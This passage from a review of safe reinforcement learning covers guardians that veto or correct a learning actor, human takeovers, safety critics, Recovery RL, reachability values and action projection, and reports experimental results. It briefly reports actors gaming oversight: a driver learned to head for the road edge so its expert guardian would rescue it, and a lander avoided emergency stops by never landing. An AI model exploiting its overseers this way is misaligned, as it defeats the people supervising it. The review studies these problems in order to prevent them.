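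In the formula, a Blocker that learns from fewer examples lowers N, and an actor that seeks out catastrophes early, perhaps in a simulation, lowers ρ. Either change reduces the human's work. The human could also take breaks while the actor is far from danger and return when it approaches something unfamiliar, but then the program that decides when to call the human must not miss any dangers itself. Recorded failures could supply the labels instead, but only if failures have already happened.

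### An expert who takes the wheel

A veto shows only that an action was wrong, while a driving instructor who grabs the wheel also demonstrates what to do instead. Peng and colleagues used this idea in the driving guardian described earlier, although the expert in their main tests was a trained policy, not a person. Whenever the expert took over, the system recorded its actions as demonstrations. The learning algorithm then raised the estimated value of the expert's actions in those situations and lowered that of the actor's own.

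An actor with an expert guardian can earn a good reward by driving badly, because the guardian then takes over and drives well. Peng and colleagues countered this with a constrained Markov decision process that limits the number of steps the guardian controls instead of the number of crashes. When they removed the limit, the actor learned to steer straight for the edge of the road. The guardian rescued it every time in training, but in tests without the guardian, the actor completed none of its trips.

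The quality of the expert matters too. Peng and colleagues prove that the expected number of failures in training, with later ones discounted, is at most:

ε/(1 − γ) × ( 1 + 1/η + Kγ/(1 − γ) )

Here ε is the expert's chance of an unsafe action at each step, η is the level of agreement the guardian requires, and K measures how wide a range of actions passes the test. The formula correctly shows that a better expert makes training safer, but the guarantee is weak. With ε at one in 1,000, γ at 0.99 and η at 0.05, the first two terms alone come to 2.1 failures. The experimental results are more reassuring than the theorem, although experts that completed only 60% or 30% of their own trips led to more crashes in training, as the theorem would suggest.

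A simple rule for when to intervene worked worse than the expert's judgement. When the guardian took over only if the car came too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road, the trained actor completed 57% of its test trips instead of 85%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of listing every dangerous situation in advance, which is also the reason for learning from a human.

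A small trial tested a human instructor. After 15,000 steps of training, the actor completed 90% of its trips, with a total cost of about 6 during training. A standard method with a constraint on average cost reached 94%, but it took 185,000 steps and incurred a cost of over 450. An actor that only imitated 15,000 steps of human driving never finished a trip. These are good results for a human guardian, but they come from one person and one road layout, and the person had to watch throughout.

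### Calling the human when failure looks likely

Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020), in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, tried to reduce how much the human had to watch. Their actor was a simulated robot arm that learned to push and pick up objects by imitation, without reinforcement learning. A second network learned to tell the expert's behaviour from the actor's. If the behaviour looked unlike the expert's for a set number of steps in a row, the system stopped the arm and asked the human whether the arm was about to fail. If the human agreed, they steered it into a better position, and the actor later trained on the correction.

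The human's answers also adjusted the alarm's sensitivity. The system required one more suspicious step before stopping the arm after a false alarm, and three fewer after a missed failure, because Ablett and colleagues considered a missed failure worse. This lets people set the trade-off between the two errors without choosing a number.

The arm learned each task to a success rate above 80% within 50 minutes. The alarm was less impressive, beating chance in most comparisons but not clearly improving with more data. It could also be slow, because the system had to wait for roughly 30 to 50 suspicious steps before the predictions were right more often than not, and an attempt lasted only 70 or 80 steps. The human still had to keep watching to catch the failures that the alarm missed. Stopping to ask also works only for slow tasks in which a pause does no harm, so it would not help in a car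 on a motorway.

### What does an intervention mean?

All these methods treat an intervention as evidence of what the actor did wrong, but recent work shows that it is easy to infer too much from that evidence.

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) considered an overseer whose only control is an emergency stop. In one example, the overseer stops a simulated lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground. An actor that learned only to avoid being stopped did so perfectly by staying away from the ground and never landing.

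How much an actor can learn from stops depends on the overseer. If the overseer stops every action except the best one, only the best policy avoids all interventions. If the overseer objects to a single action in a single situation, almost any policy will do. Pronovost and colleagues therefore start from an existing policy π₀ that knows something about the task, and train a new policy π to score well on:

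−φ(s, a) − ω × D( π(s) ‖ π₀(s) )

The first term is the probability φ of an intervention, and the second, weighted by ω, measures how far the new policy departs from the old one. The new policy therefore changes the behavior the overseer objects to and otherwise stays close to the old policy. This method consistently improved results in tests, particularly where interventions were rare or uninformative, but it needs a reasonable policy to start from. The actors in *Trial without Error* could learn what to do from the game score. Peng and colleagues removed the reward altogether, and their driver still completed 79% of its trips, presumably because their expert objected to any action the expert would be unlikely to take and then demonstrated an alternative.

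People may also intervene for reasons other than danger. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. When people took over, the robot's proposed action was on average about as good as at any other time. Those moments differed in that progress had stalled or gone backwards over the preceding steps. The people's corrections were worse than the actions of a well-trained policy and often followed a different strategy, such as grasping an object from the other side.

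This makes it hard to train a Blocker on ordinary takeovers, because many of the labels would mark impatience rather than danger. A network that judges each moment without seeing the preceding steps might be unable to predict these labels. Saunders and colleagues largely avoided the problem because two of them oversaw the agent themselves and had agreed beforehand on what counted as a catastrophe.

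Teegavarapu and colleagues treat a correction as a hint and give the actor a small bonus for actions the human supplied. Ordinary value learning would pass some of that bonus back to the steps before the takeover, teaching the actor to get into situations that prompt one, as the driver without a takeover limit did. They therefore use a separate critic that applies the bonus only to the corrections. On three tasks with a real robot arm, the method raised success rates by 10% to 50% over other methods and cut human effort by almost 30%.

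People are also inconsistent. *GAINS* (2026) handles this by estimating the range of an action's possible results, not just the average, and choosing actions whose bad results are least bad. It reduced unsafe exploration in simulation and on two real robots.

### Replacing most of the human's work

If people mostly step in because a robot is stuck, a program might do that part of the job. Several systems from 2026 attempt this, and all use as a baseline HIL-SERL, a method in which a human operator takes control of a robot arm whenever its training goes wrong. The 2026 systems are only loosely guardians, because they mainly monitor progress.

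Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, argue that most human effort goes into attempts that are safe but unproductive. Their monitor estimates how close the robot is to finishing, V, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adds up the recent shortfall in progress:

R = (1 − V) × Σ γⁱ(expected gain − actual gain, i steps ago)

If the robot should gain 0.02 per step and has gained nothing for five steps, then, ignoring discounting, R is about 0.07 when V is 0.3 but only 0.01 when V is 0.9. A robot that is nearly done can therefore stall for longer before R becomes high. When R is high, a recovery policy steers the arm towards a promising position saved from earlier attempts. On five real tasks, the share of steps that needed a human fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, and successes rose from 81 to 88 out of 100 test attempts (20 per task).

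Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, use fixed rules and a single recorded demonstration. If the arm strays more than 2 centimetres from the demonstrated path, their system, AutoSERL, guides it back, unless that would mean going backwards. If the arm gets stuck near the object, the system moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. On five of six tasks, training took no longer than with human supervision. However, the rules contain no information about obstacles, so the arm avoids collisions only because the person who gave the demonstration kept clear of them.

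*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares these systems with a new one on five real-robot tasks. The new system learns during training when to leave the actor alone and when to use one of two automatic helpers. One helper steers the arm back towards a demonstrated path, and the other follows a programmed plan for the task.

| System | Average success | Steps under human control |
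|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

AutoSERL did worse here than in the tests by Liu and colleagues. In one attempt the gripper closed without grasping the ring, and the rules still guided the arm along the rest of the path. UniIntervene++ reopened the gripper and tried again, but only because someone had programmed that step into a plan. When Lin and colleagues removed the programmed plans, success fell to zero on the two tasks they checked.

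Some form of help, nearly all of it automatic, was still active in about 56% of training steps. The remaining human takeovers came mostly early in training, when the inexperienced actor got into unsafe states, so the human was still needed mainly to deal with danger. The percentages also count only the steps in which a person was steering, whereas the formula from *Trial without Error* counts all the time spent watching. Training runs with UniIntervene++ lasted 29 to 131 minutes, and an operator who has to be ready to stop the arm is busy throughout each run.

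## Can a guardian learn from the failures themselves?

Collecting vetoes takes hours of a person's time, but a computer can record many failures with nobody watching. For example, a simulator can log each crash, and a sensor can detect that a robot has fallen over. The problem is to work out from these failures which earlier actions the guardian should have blocked.

### Predicting an imminent catastrophe

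*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) takes the simplest approach to learning from failures, which is to treat the last few states before every catastrophe as dangerous. The method was meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting, which made actors relapse in Pong. In the paper's game Adventure Seeker, a player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but dies if it walks off the top. A standard deep reinforcement learning agent learned the solution of climbing to a certain height and then stepping back, but with more training it ended up climbing all the time.

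Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the *fear model*. After each catastrophe, the system put the preceding k states into a store of dangerous states, which it kept for good, and the earlier states of that attempt into a store of safe ones. The fear model trained on equal numbers from both stores and gave each state a score F between 0 and 1. The actor then learned from a reduced target:

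target = r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The system has a monitor, but the monitor's output only changes what the actor learns. Nothing in the system blocks an action, so it is not a guardian.

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 attempts. Cart-Pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, was harder. With k set to 5, some agents survived for millions of steps and others kept failing. In the failing runs, the fear score rose above zero only in the last five moves, when it was too late to keep the pole from falling. Lipton and colleagues therefore raised k to 20. In the more successful runs, the score was often between 0.1 and 0.5, which gave the agent a gradual warning.

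The results on Atari games were mixed. In Asteroids, the agent died less often and scored more. In Seaquest, it scored more but died about as often as before, perhaps because the game rewards risky play enough to outweigh the penalty. Lipton and colleagues also prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the average loss per step from the penalty is at most λ times the share of time the best policy spends in the danger zone. With the λ of 40 they used in Adventure Seeker, even a 2% share allows a loss of 0.8 out of a possible 1.

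Connecting a fear model to an override would raise two further difficulties. The designer has to know in advance how many steps of warning the machine needs. The scores also overstate the probability of catastrophe, because dangerous states are far more common in the training data than in operation. If 1% of all states are dangerous, a state that leads to catastrophe 10% of the time would get a score of about 92%. A designer can tune a penalty to allow for this, but a guardian that blocked everything scoring above 50% would block far too much.

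*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) continues the work on fear signals, using one modeled on biological fear and based on a memory of earlier experience. Most guardians have used other approaches.

### Counting the risk that comes later

A safety critic needs no fixed warning period, because it covers failure at any time in the future. Let p be the chance that the action causes a failure immediately. Then:

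risk(s, a) = p + (1 − p) × E[ risk(s′, a′) ]

The second term is the chance of surviving this step multiplied by the average risk that follows. Suppose an action has a 2% chance of causing a failure immediately. If it doesn't, there is a 10% chance of reaching a state from which the actor fails half the time, and a 90% chance of no further danger. The total risk is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.069, so a guardian with a 5% threshold blocks the action. If the guardian instead used a classifier that had learned only whether the next step ends in failure, it would estimate the risk at 2% and allow the action.

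The critic can learn this without being given the probabilities. It goes through recorded steps one at a time. If a state is a failure, the target for its score is 1. Otherwise the target is the critic's current estimate for the next state and action, multiplied by a discount factor γ. After a crash, the score rises first for the step before it, then for earlier steps, one by one. Averaged over many records, the scores come to reflect how often each action leads to failure.

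*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) traces learned risk estimates back to Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), and a learned safety function with a backup policy to Hans and colleagues (2008). Its own contribution was to train the critic where failures do no harm and then use it to protect an actor learning a new task.

They also addressed who chooses the next action a′, which the formula leaves open. One of their test environments has a narrow bridge between two pits of lava. A careful step onto the bridge is fairly safe if more careful steps follow, but very dangerous if the actor then moves at random. A critic that learns from all of an actor's past experience, including its early random movements, will be too pessimistic, so Srinivasan and colleagues train their critic on recent attempts in which it was already filtering the actor's choices. The resulting score applies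 to one actor under one guardian and may be wrong for a different actor or for the same actor without the guardian.

To choose an action, the system draws several from the actor, discards those above the risk threshold and picks one of the rest. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk and has no other fallback.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. On the lava task, the actor fell in only 1% of attempts. The threshold worked as hoped on this task, with the actor walking around the lava at 5% and taking the bridge at 20%. A four-legged robot that had practised running at 0.3 metres per second learned to run at 0.4, and fell about 5% of the time. A robot trained with the same learning algorithm but no critic fell about three times as often. A robot hand turning a cube dropped it less often with this method than with any other, but it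 was overcautious and turned the cube less well than a hand trained without a critic. These rates exclude failures during practice.

The method has a safety proof, but the proof relies on strong assumptions. The critic has to be exactly right, practice has to cover every situation that the actor meets later, and a safe action must always exist. The proof also assumes that any action that can cause an immediate failure does so with a probability above the threshold. It therefore doesn't cover rare accidents, which are the hardest to learn about.

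### Recovery RL

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) pairs the safety critic with a separate recovery policy as a fallback. The actor learns only to maximize the task reward, while the recovery policy learns only to lower the critic's estimate of risk. The recovery policy takes over whenever the actor proposes an action whose estimated risk is above the threshold. The critic and the recovery policy both train on recorded failures before the actor takes its first action, and they keep learning afterwards.

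The researchers produced those failures on purpose. For the navigation tasks, they started the robot in random places and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In another task, a simulated gripper had to lift a red block without toppling the blocks around it. They guided the gripper towards the block and added random jitter when it got close.

The researchers tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks and one task on a physical surgical robot, which had to move its tool to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching any obstacles. They scored each method by dividing its number of successes plus 1 by its number of safety violations plus 1. In simulation, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best of five earlier methods. On the physical robot, it scored 3 times higher than the best alternative, though the researchers ran only two alternatives there and repeated each experiment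 three times.

This was a fairer test than many in this field, because four of the five earlier methods used the same critic, trained on the same failures. Those four used it to adjust the actor's training (one also filtered actions), and none had a separate recovery policy. The score is less satisfactory, because an actor with 100 successes and 4 violations gets 20.2, while one with 300 successes and 14 violations gets 20.1, despite having more than three times as many violations. This scoring may be acceptable when failures are toppled blocks, but not when each failure is serious.

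Thananjeyan and colleagues also report how they set the critic and what was happening when violations occurred, which makes it possible to work out how much warning the guardian gave. With a discount factor γ, a certain failure n steps ahead has a score of γⁿ, and the alarm sounds only when that exceeds the threshold. For the versions whose recovery policy works without a model of the environment:

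| Task | γ | Threshold | Warning before a certain failure | Violations with recovery already active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps | 83% |
| Lifting a block | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 steps | 95% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps | 55% |
| Surgical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps | 0% |

In the maze, a threshold of 0.15 let the actor continue towards a certain collision until two steps before impact, so the threshold can't be read as a 15% chance of failure. A larger γ would have given more warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if γ is too large, the estimated danger spreads over so much of the map that the critic can no longer distinguish safe places from unsafe ones.

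In the maze and in the simpler block task, the recovery policy was usually in control when the violation happened. The monitor had detected the danger, but the fallback failed to prevent the violation. Late alarms also count as fallback failures here. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the alarm could call a human, but two steps would not give a human much time. On the surgical robot, the critic detected none of the dangers that led to violations.

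On the task with the blocks, a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model of the environment did much better than one that simply followed the critic, probably because planning made up for some of the critic's errors.

The system did much worse without any training on recorded failures. Freezing the critic and recovery policy after that training reduced performance far less. But the system did not need many failures. In the simpler block task, 363 of the 20,000 recorded steps contained a failure. Performance remained good with only 1,000 steps, which would contain about 18 failures at the same rate, and declined with fewer.

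### Teaching a real robot to walk

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues at Google (2022) trained a real four-legged robot under a guardian without a safety critic. They argued that engineers already know a good deal about how such robots fall, and that a neural network may be wrong in states it has not seen, so they wrote the alarm conditions by hand. The fallback took over if the robot's body was lower than 20 centimetres or higher than 30, tilted by more than about 15 degrees, or moved sideways or rolled too fast. The engineers adjusted these limits themselves, based on how the robot behaved while it moved at random.

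The fallback was a controller that brought the robot back to a stable stance. In simulation, the guardian returned control only after a model predicted that the actor would avoid the alarm conditions for a number of steps. Checking further ahead cut falls on one task from 551 to 204 and reduced the reward only slightly, from 1,517 to 1,433. The real robot did not have enough computing power for this, so the fallback ran for one second each time.

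In 45 minutes of training, the robot learned to walk with 34% less energy than its standard trot, without falling. The share of steps controlled by the fallback dropped from 20% to almost none. The robot also learned a catwalk gait, with its feet 40.9% closer together than normal, in 29 minutes and again without falling. Balancing on two legs was much harder. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) reports four falls in 28 minutes of training. The fallback controlled 82.5% of steps at the start and still controlled 67.5% at the end, so the low number of falls was due more to the fallback than to what the actor had learned.

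Yang and colleagues compared their guardian with a version of Recovery RL. In the first round of catwalk training on the real robot, neither one let the robot fall, but the safety critic handed control to the fallback on 75.6% of steps and the handwritten rules on 6.8%. The simulated catwalk gave a fuller comparison:

| Monitor | Falls | Steps under the fallback | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety critic | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |
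| Handwritten rules | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| Handwritten rules, strictest limits | 275 | 246,651 | 677 |

Tightening the rules reduced falls but also lowered reward. The critic led to more falls and more interventions than the standard rules, so changing its threshold alone would probably not have fixed it.

The critic's training may be the main reason. Yang and colleagues trained it in simulation on a policy that tried to fall as often as possible, and it then overestimated the risk of falling when the actor was trying to walk. Srinivasan and colleagues had warned about this pessimism. The result is good evidence against training a critic on worst-case behaviour, but weaker evidence against learning from failures in general.

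### What failures cost

A learned monitor needs examples of failure, so its designers must decide where failures are acceptable. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest using simulation, a robot that moves slowly or has a person standing by, or existing records of accidents. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest staging gentle versions of failures, such as carefully tipping a glass over instead of shattering it. Hospitals cannot stage failures, but a monitor could learn from those already in their records.

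Making the recordings can take little time. In the first version of their paper, Thananjeyan and colleagues report that recording 10,000 steps on the surgical robot took around three hours, somewhat less time than the human spent overseeing Pong. The recordings don't have to show the robot doing its task, so one set can serve for several tasks in the same surroundings. The designer must also choose γ and the threshold by trial and error. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that this too must happen in the practice environment, because trying bad settings on the real task would be unsafe.

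The drawback is that the safe setting differs from the one where failures do harm. A guardian can learn from a glass that tips over slowly which movements knock it over, but perhaps not how fast the robot can move beside an ordinary glass. The walking robot's critic was trained in simulation and was far too cautious on the real robot. A critic that was not cautious enough would be worse, because the guardian would allow dangerous actions without any sign that something was wrong.

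Rare failures are a harder problem. If an action causes a failure once in 1,000 tries, a record of 1,000 tries has a 37% chance of containing no failures, and a critic trained on such a failure-free record would learn that the action is safe. More data would help, but the guardian prevents the failures that the critic needs to learn from. The human overseer in Pong faced the same shortage of examples once the actor had learned to act safely. A permanent store of dangerous states, like the one Lipton and colleagues used, keeps the monitor from forgetting old failures but adds no examples of new ones.

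### Learning from near misses

One way to need fewer failures is to learn from attempts that almost failed. Under a yes-or-no label, a car that passes a cone with 30 centimetres to spare looks the same as a car in an empty car park. If the system can measure the distance to failure, ℓ(s), it can learn the smallest distance that will ever occur. *CrossSafe* (2026), which aims at safety filters that work across robots with different bodies, uses this target:

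V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }

This is the margin from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, described earlier, but without the disturbance. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the disturbance. With or without it, a network can estimate V from recorded steps, which avoids computing V on a grid and makes the method usable for machines with many joints.

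The equation has a defect as a learning rule. Take a car parked 10 metres from a wall with its engine off, so that its next state is the same as its present one. The equation becomes V = min{10, V}, which is true if V is 10 but also if V is 3 or −5. A network that starts with a wrong estimate has no reason to correct it. *λ-Reachability* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, gives the usual remedy, which it credits to Fisac and colleagues in 2019. For a fixed policy, with positive numbers meaning safety, it is:

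V(s) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), V(s′) }

With γ at 0.99, the only solution for the parked car is now 10. But the discount can also make an unsafe state look safe. If a car is 10 metres from a wall and its next state is a collision with a margin of −1, the true value is −1. With γ at 0.9, the formula gives 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1, so the car counts as safe one step before it crashes. With γ at 0.99, the value is −0.89 and the car counts as unsafe. Designers therefore want γ close to 1, even though learning is slower there.

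Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, worked on a related problem with ordinary rewards. Their critic is trained with a small reward for each step at a safe distance and a penalty for a failure. Discounting shrinks a fixed penalty. With γ at 0.99, a penalty of 100 for a crash 300 steps away counts for only about 5 now, and the rewards for the safe steps before the crash can outweigh it. Their penalty therefore grows with time at exactly the rate at which discounting shrinks it. In theory, a state's value is then positive if the machine can still be saved and negative if it can't.

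In theory, the threshold should have been zero. For their trained critic, they instead found a threshold of 67.38 by trying different settings in a simulated task where a car had to drive around an obstacle. With this threshold, the car completed all its test drives without a violation and earned more reward than the other methods that were equally safe. They also used the filter to keep a real soft robotic limb within a set region, which is a useful test because soft limbs are hard to model.

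*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) goes further in separating the effect of the discount from the meaning of the score. It argues that earlier discounted formulas either changed what the score meant or lacked a matching rule for learning it. It proposes a rule that keeps the boundary between safe and unsafe states in the right place, and its numerical results closely match the exact calculation.

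*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead changes the critic's target, giving credit only when the machine first reaches a known safe set without a violation on the way. With a discount factor of 0.99, the score is about 0.90 for arriving after 10 steps, about 0.37 after 100 steps, and 0 for never arriving. Discounting lowers the score for a late arrival but cannot give a positive score to a state from which the machine cannot reach the safe set without a violation.

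These refinements make better use of each recorded step, and researchers are already applying the discounted margin to new problems, as in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026). But the refinements do less to reduce the amount of data needed. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that learned safety values need many samples, which is a problem when a machine has a limited number of attempts. Near misses also help only if somebody can measure them. It is possible to measure a toppling block's tilt or a car's distance to the wall, but it is much harder to say how close a robot came to cracking the glass in its hand.

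## What happens after the guardian objects, and how does that change what the actor learns?

After the guardian rejects an action, the machine still has to do something. The guardian can stop the machine, remove forbidden actions from the actor's options, ask for another proposal, make the smallest acceptable correction, or hand control to a fallback policy. Corrections and fallback policies complicate the actor's training because the actor proposes one action and then sees the results of another.

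### When is each response unsafe?

Stopping or refusing to act is safe only where a pause does no harm, which rules it out for a car on a motorway.

*Masking*, which pre-shields use, removes forbidden actions before the actor chooses. If the actor gives three actions probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the guardian forbids the first, the other two rise to 75% and 25%. This suits a short list of actions. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) points out that designers can train a classifier on recorded data to prune such a list, but that a continuous action, such as a steering angle, has infinitely many possible values. Masking also fails when every action is dangerous. In that case, the Road Runner Blocker allowed the action with the lowest danger score, which could still be deadly.

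Asking the actor for another proposal works with continuous actions, but only if the actor has a reasonable chance of proposing something safe. If 1% of its proposals are safe, ten attempts have about a 10% chance of producing a safe one. The machine also keeps moving during those attempts.

The smallest correction preserves most of what the actor proposed, but it puts the machine at the edge of what the guardian allows, where a small error in the guardian's model can cause harm. It also requires a way to measure how far apart two actions are. This is easy for steering angles, since 3 degrees is closer to 2 degrees than to 10, but in a video game "fire" is no closer to "left" than to "right".

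A fallback policy can carry out a manoeuvre that takes many steps, such as braking to a halt. It doesn't have to be good at the task, but it is unsafe if it starts too late or can't cope with the situation, as often happened in the Recovery RL maze. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) use a cautious policy learned from records or in a simulator as the fallback. Their system explores optimistically but makes pessimistic predictions when deciding whether to fall back. They prove that it stays safe throughout learning and still converges to an optimal policy.

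Designers can combine these responses. Dalal and colleagues describe industrial systems in which an inefficient but conservative policy takes over near a limit and runs until the system is well away from it. They present small corrections partly as a way to make these takeovers rarer.

### Calculating the smallest correction

Dalal and colleagues consider machines with a measurable *safety signal*, such as a temperature, that must stay below a limit. Their guardian, the *safety layer*, predicts the signal one step ahead:

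next signal ≈ c + g·a

Here c is the current value and a is the action, written as a list of numbers. The sensitivity g gives the change in the signal for each unit of each number in the action, and g·a multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results. A small neural network calculates g from the current state. The guardian has to find the action closest to the actor's proposal a₀ that keeps the signal within the limit C:

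minimise ½‖a − a₀‖² subject to c + g·a ≤ C

If the proposal already meets the limit, it goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise, the closest acceptable action lies exactly on the limit. The shortest way there is along the direction of g, because moving at right angles to g changes the action without changing the signal. The answer must therefore have the form a = a₀ − λg. Putting this into c + g·a = C gives the size of the correction:

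λ = (c + g·a₀ − C) / (g·g)

The top of the fraction is the predicted overshoot. If it is negative, λ is set to zero.

Suppose the signal is now 0.8 and the limit is 1. The sensitivity is (0.5, 0), so only the first number in the action affects the signal. The actor proposes (1, 0.3).

1. The predicted signal is 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0.3 = 1.3, an overshoot of 0.3.
2. g·g is 0.25, so λ is 0.3 / 0.25 = 1.2.
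3. The corrected action is (1 − 1.2 × 0.5, 0.3) = (0.4, 0.3).

The new prediction is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1, exactly at the limit. The calculation takes three lines of code and almost no computing time.

The formula is this simple because Dalal and colleagues assume that at most one limit matters at a time. Suppose the second number in the action also drives a pressure, which is now at 0.9 with a limit of 1 and a sensitivity of (0, 1). The proposed 0.3 would raise the pressure to 1.2. The formula corrects only for the limit with the largest λ. Here λ is 1.2 for the temperature and 0.2 for the pressure, so the formula would correct for the temperature and the pressure would exceed its limit. Dalal and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable for a machine avoiding obstacles, since only one obstacle is closest at any moment. For other systems, they suggest combining several limits into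 one signal.

The prediction also covers only one step. A spaceship drifting quickly towards a wall may be within the limit now but unable to stop in time. Dalal and colleagues dealt with this by setting the limits short of the walls, so that in a corridor one unit wide, corrections began 0.05 units from each wall. This is much cruder than calculating a safe set, and a heavier or faster machine would need a wider margin.

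The safety layer was tested on four simulated tasks. In two of them, a ball had to follow a moving target inside a box, and in the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. The actor with the safety layer never broke a limit in any of the ten training runs on each task. Other actors trained without the layer and were instead penalised for going near the boundary. A significant share of their episodes ended in a violation at all six widths tried for the penalised zone. In the spaceship tasks, only the actor with the safety layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept hitting a wall and starting again.

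The count of zero doesn't include limits broken during preparation. To train the network that calculates g, Dalal and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task, ending an episode whenever it broke a limit. When they collected data by repeating one random action for a whole episode, the network's predictions became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well. They conclude that the variety of actions in the data matters more than prediction accuracy. A designer therefore can't judge such a guardian by its prediction error alone.

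### Which action gets the credit?

Suppose the actor proposed (1, 0.3), the machine carried out (0.4, 0.3), and a reward of 5 followed. The learning algorithm can credit the reward to either action. If it credits the proposal, it treats the guardian as part of the environment, and the actor learns what happens when it proposes 1. If it credits the executed action, the critic learns what 0.4 does, but the algorithm needs another way to adjust an actor that proposed 1.

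*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares these options for guardians that make the smallest correction. The first treats the guardian as part of the environment. The second treats it as the last stage of the policy. In that version, the critic scores only executed actions, and the algorithm calculates how changing the proposal would change the executed action.

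They prove that the best achievable performance is the same in both versions. In each, the state leads to a proposal, the proposal to a corrected action, and the corrected action to a reward and a new state. The versions differ only in whether the guardian counts as part of the actor or part of the environment, so every safe policy in one has a counterpart in the other with the same results.

For some algorithms, even the learning is identical whether the designer treats the guardian as part of the actor or part of the environment. The algorithm A2C estimates the value of states but not of individual actions. Its updates depend on the states visited and the rewards received, which are the same either way. Markgraf and colleagues prove that two such learners that start out identical remain identical after every update. The choice matters for algorithms such as TD3, whose critic scores individual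 actions and whose actor changes its proposals to raise the score.

### Different proposals with the same result

In the worked example, a proposal of (0.7, 0.3) would have taken the signal to 1.15, and the safety layer would have corrected it to (0.4, 0.3), the same action as before. The reward would also be the same, so the actor cannot learn that 0.7 was closer to safe than 1.0. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*.

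Aliasing can prevent an actor from finding a better action. Suppose the best first number is 0.2, which is safe, and the actor currently proposes 0.7, so it should lower its proposal. If the guardian is part of the environment, a critic that has learned perfectly gives 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 the same score, because the guardian changes all three to 0.4. The score therefore gives the actor no direction in which to improve.

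If the guardian is part of the policy, the critic scores only executed actions and can correctly rate 0.2 above 0.4. But the actor doesn't learn from this when it proposes 0.7 and the guardian reduces that to 0.4. Lowering the proposal to 0.6 would still result in 0.4, so the algorithm calculates that the proposal has no effect and doesn't change it.

Markgraf and colleagues expected the zero slope to hinder learning more in the second version, where it is exact and appears in every correction. In the first version, the critic is never perfect in practice, and its errors may leave some slope for the actor to follow.

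### Should a correction carry a penalty?

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w × ‖proposed action − executed action‖²

With a weight w of 1, the penalty is now 0.36 for proposing 1.0 and 0.09 for proposing 0.7, so the actor can learn that 0.7 is better. Markgraf and colleagues note that proportional penalties have often worked better than fixed ones, including on real drones.

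If the guardian is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward can't restore the missing effect of the proposal, so the designer has to adjust the actor directly. One way is to add a *distance loss*, which pulls each proposal towards its corrected version. It can bring the proposal from 0.7 to 0.4 but no further, and it doesn't account for later consequences. Markgraf and colleagues therefore added a second critic, the *penalty critic*, which predicts the total of future penalties. It can steer the actor away from situations that lead to later corrections.

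They tested all these versions on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a drone, steering past obstacles, and running a building's heat pump and battery. The table gives the average return for TD3, using the best of four penalty weights for each remedy. Returns are negative, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Task | Guardian in environment | With reward penalty | Guardian in policy | With distance loss | With penalty critic |
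|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Heating and battery | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Putting the guardian in the policy gave the worst result on three tasks when no remedy was used, as the theory suggested, but the best result on three tasks with a remedy. The penalty critic did better when good actions were also safe. The distance loss did better on the obstacle task, where the shortest path runs close to the obstacles and the best safe action is usually on the boundary. Returns varied a lot between runs, so the smaller differences may mean little. Training also took about 3.5 to 12.5 times as long with the guardian in the policy, so putting it in the environment is a sensible starting point.

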